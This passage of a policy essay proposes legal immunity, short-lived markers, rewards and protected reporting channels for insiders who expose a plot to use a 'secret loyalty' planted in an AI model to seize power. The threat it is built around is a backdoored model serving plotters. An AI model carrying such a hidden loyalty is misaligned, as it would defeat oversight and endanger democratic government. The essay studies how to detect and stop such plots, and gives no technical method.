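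A new law could make immunity automatic for the first person who reports a plot, tells the truth about it and hands over the available evidence. The European laws that spare a plotter who reports in time show that a criminal code can include such an offer. Automatic immunity would be easier to trust than today's programmes, and the history of antitrust leniency suggests that certainty matters. But Congress can't foresee every case, and someone who had done terrible things might qualify. Congress could exclude killings and other serious violence, and keep immunity automatic for other crimes when the conditions are met.

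The law should also include a marker, which the engineer's lawyer could get by describing the plot in general terms, without naming her or the company. It would have to expire much sooner than an antitrust marker, perhaps after two or three days, because the plotters might be about to act.

### Who qualifies, and what they receive

All four existing programmes exclude the head of the organisation, and three also exclude anyone who led the crime. Exclusion by job title is easier to apply, and it lets the chief executive's helpers be sure that they qualify. If leading the crime also disqualified people, the engineer who designed the secret loyalty might worry that a prosecutor would call her an originator. But in a very small plot, either kind of exclusion would noticeably reduce the helpers' fear of betrayal, as it does in a small cartel. A reasonable compromise would exclude only a single,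 clear leader from immunity but promise that person a much shorter sentence for stopping the plot.

Paying a reward is harder than in a cartel case. The antitrust rewards programme and the Corporate Whistleblower Awards programme both pay a share of the money the government recovers. The latter can pay up to 30% of the first $100 million, and since May 2025 its least culpable participants can get both non-prosecution and an award. Sidley's *DOJ Loosens the Whistleblower Program's Bar on "Other Program" Claimants* (2026) notes that it covers fraud in government contracts. But if the authorities stop a coup early, the plotters may not have made any money from it, in which case there would be no reward.

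The government would have to pay a fixed sum from public funds, as the US State Department does for information that helps prevent terrorism. The sum would have to be large. Ganz and Koch cite self-reported median pay of about $557,000 a year for engineers at Anthropic, so replacing five years' pay would cost about $2.8 million. A reward that size might persuade someone already uneasy about the plot, but it would be less likely to win over a helper who expected to share in running the country.

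Beri and Baker share the economists' concern that people might stage a crime to collect a large reward. Long prison sentences for everyone else would make staging a coup unattractive, but it would still be wise to refuse a reward to anyone who started the plot or recruited others.

The engineer may also have a lot to lose if her employer retaliates. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, risked losing nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after media coverage. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would make contracts that waive its protections unenforceable, but Sayidali and colleagues argue that this helps only after somebody has spoken. An employee may not know that a confidentiality clause is invalid, or may fear an expensive lawsuit, even one she would win. The US Securities and Exchange Commission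 (SEC), which regulates financial markets, deals with this by punishing companies merely for imposing such clauses, and one penalty in fiscal 2024 came to $18 million.

Sayidali and colleagues also want Congress to state that taking back an employee's shares counts as retaliation. They note that the bills leave out unpaid outside testers, who might be the first to notice a secret loyalty. Ganz and Koch add that many employees at AI companies aren't US citizens and could lose their right to stay in the country if they were fired. They propose letting whistleblowers stay temporarily if their claims have a reasonable basis. Immunity would be much less attractive to the engineer if she still lost her shares or her visa.

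False reports would be common. The SEC received about 24,980 tips in fiscal 2024 and rewarded 47 whistleblowers. Beri and Baker argue that false tips do little harm if the authorities can reject them, because wrongdoing becomes more attractive only when innocent companies often get punished too. But accusing a company's leaders of planning a coup is more dangerous than accusing them of fraud, because a rival could use the accusation to damage the company and a government could use it as an excuse to seize its models. The law should therefore withdraw immunity from anyone who lies, and require independent evidence before the authorities do anything drastic.

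The authorities would also need technical staff who could examine a model quickly, because a coup could be over in the time the EU gives authorities to respond to a whistleblower's report. As Ganz and Koch note, EU authorities must acknowledge a report within seven days and respond to its substance within three months.

### When officials belong to the plot

The existing programmes depend on honest federal prosecutors. If the president or the attorney general were part of the plot, the Justice Department could refuse the engineer an agreement and pass her name to the chief executive. It could also say it already knew about the crime, which would disqualify her. She would need somebody else to report to.

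Judges are more independent, but they can't normally grant immunity unless prosecutors or Congress ask for it. Under an automatic immunity law, a judge could dismiss charges against the engineer over the prosecutors' objections if she showed that she had met the conditions. She could prove that she was first by filing a sealed report with a court. Whistleblowers who sue under the False Claims Act already file in secret, but they must also send their evidence to the Justice Department, and a coup report would need an exception to that rule. Even then, the court could only record her report and protect her from conviction, since it has no investigators to send to the company.

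Congress can investigate, and the AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect reports to any of its members. Congress can also obtain use immunity for a witness, as it did for Oliver North. This takes a majority vote in either chamber or a two-thirds vote of a committee, and Congress must notify the attorney general at least ten days before it asks a court for the order. The attorney general can then delay the order for up to 20 days. If the attorney general belonged to the plot, the conspirators could have up to a month's warning. Congress could let a small bipartisan committee grant immunity in secret for this kind of case, though the committee might include the president's allies.

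A state government may be the best alternative in the United States. Under SB 53, risk staff can already report to California's attorney general, whom the president can't dismiss. Nor can the president pardon crimes under state law. If a state grants the engineer immunity and compels her to testify, she also gets use immunity from federal prosecutors, a rule that dates from *Murphy v. Waterfront Commission* (1964). California could search a company in San Francisco but would struggle to stop a plot inside the army.

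A foreign government could offer the engineer asylum and publicise the plot, but it couldn't protect her from prosecution in the United States. The immunity for revealing trade secrets covers only disclosures to American officials and lawyers, so giving technical details to another country could itself be a serious crime. The EU's AI Office, which has an online tool for whistleblowers, would be a safer choice for a European employee reporting a breach of EU law.

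AIWI, a non-profit that supports AI whistleblowers, has proposed amending the AI Whistleblower Protection Act to also protect people who go public when official channels have failed or would be futile, or when the danger is serious and imminent. Ganz and Koch, whose guide AIWI published, advise against protecting public disclosure in American laws because it would be unprecedented. The case for protecting it is strongest when the authorities are involved in a coup, since publicity could warn soldiers and officials whose help the plotters still need.

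The engineer could also report to several authorities at once. Suppose each has a 60% chance of acting on her report and a 10% chance of passing it to the plotters, and that these chances are independent from one authority to the next. If she tells three, the chance that at least one acts rises to about 94%, and the chance that the plotters find out rises to about 27%. Telling all three makes sense if an honest authority could stop the plot before its leaders could react. If the leaders were ready to strike, she might do better to tell only the authority she trusted most.
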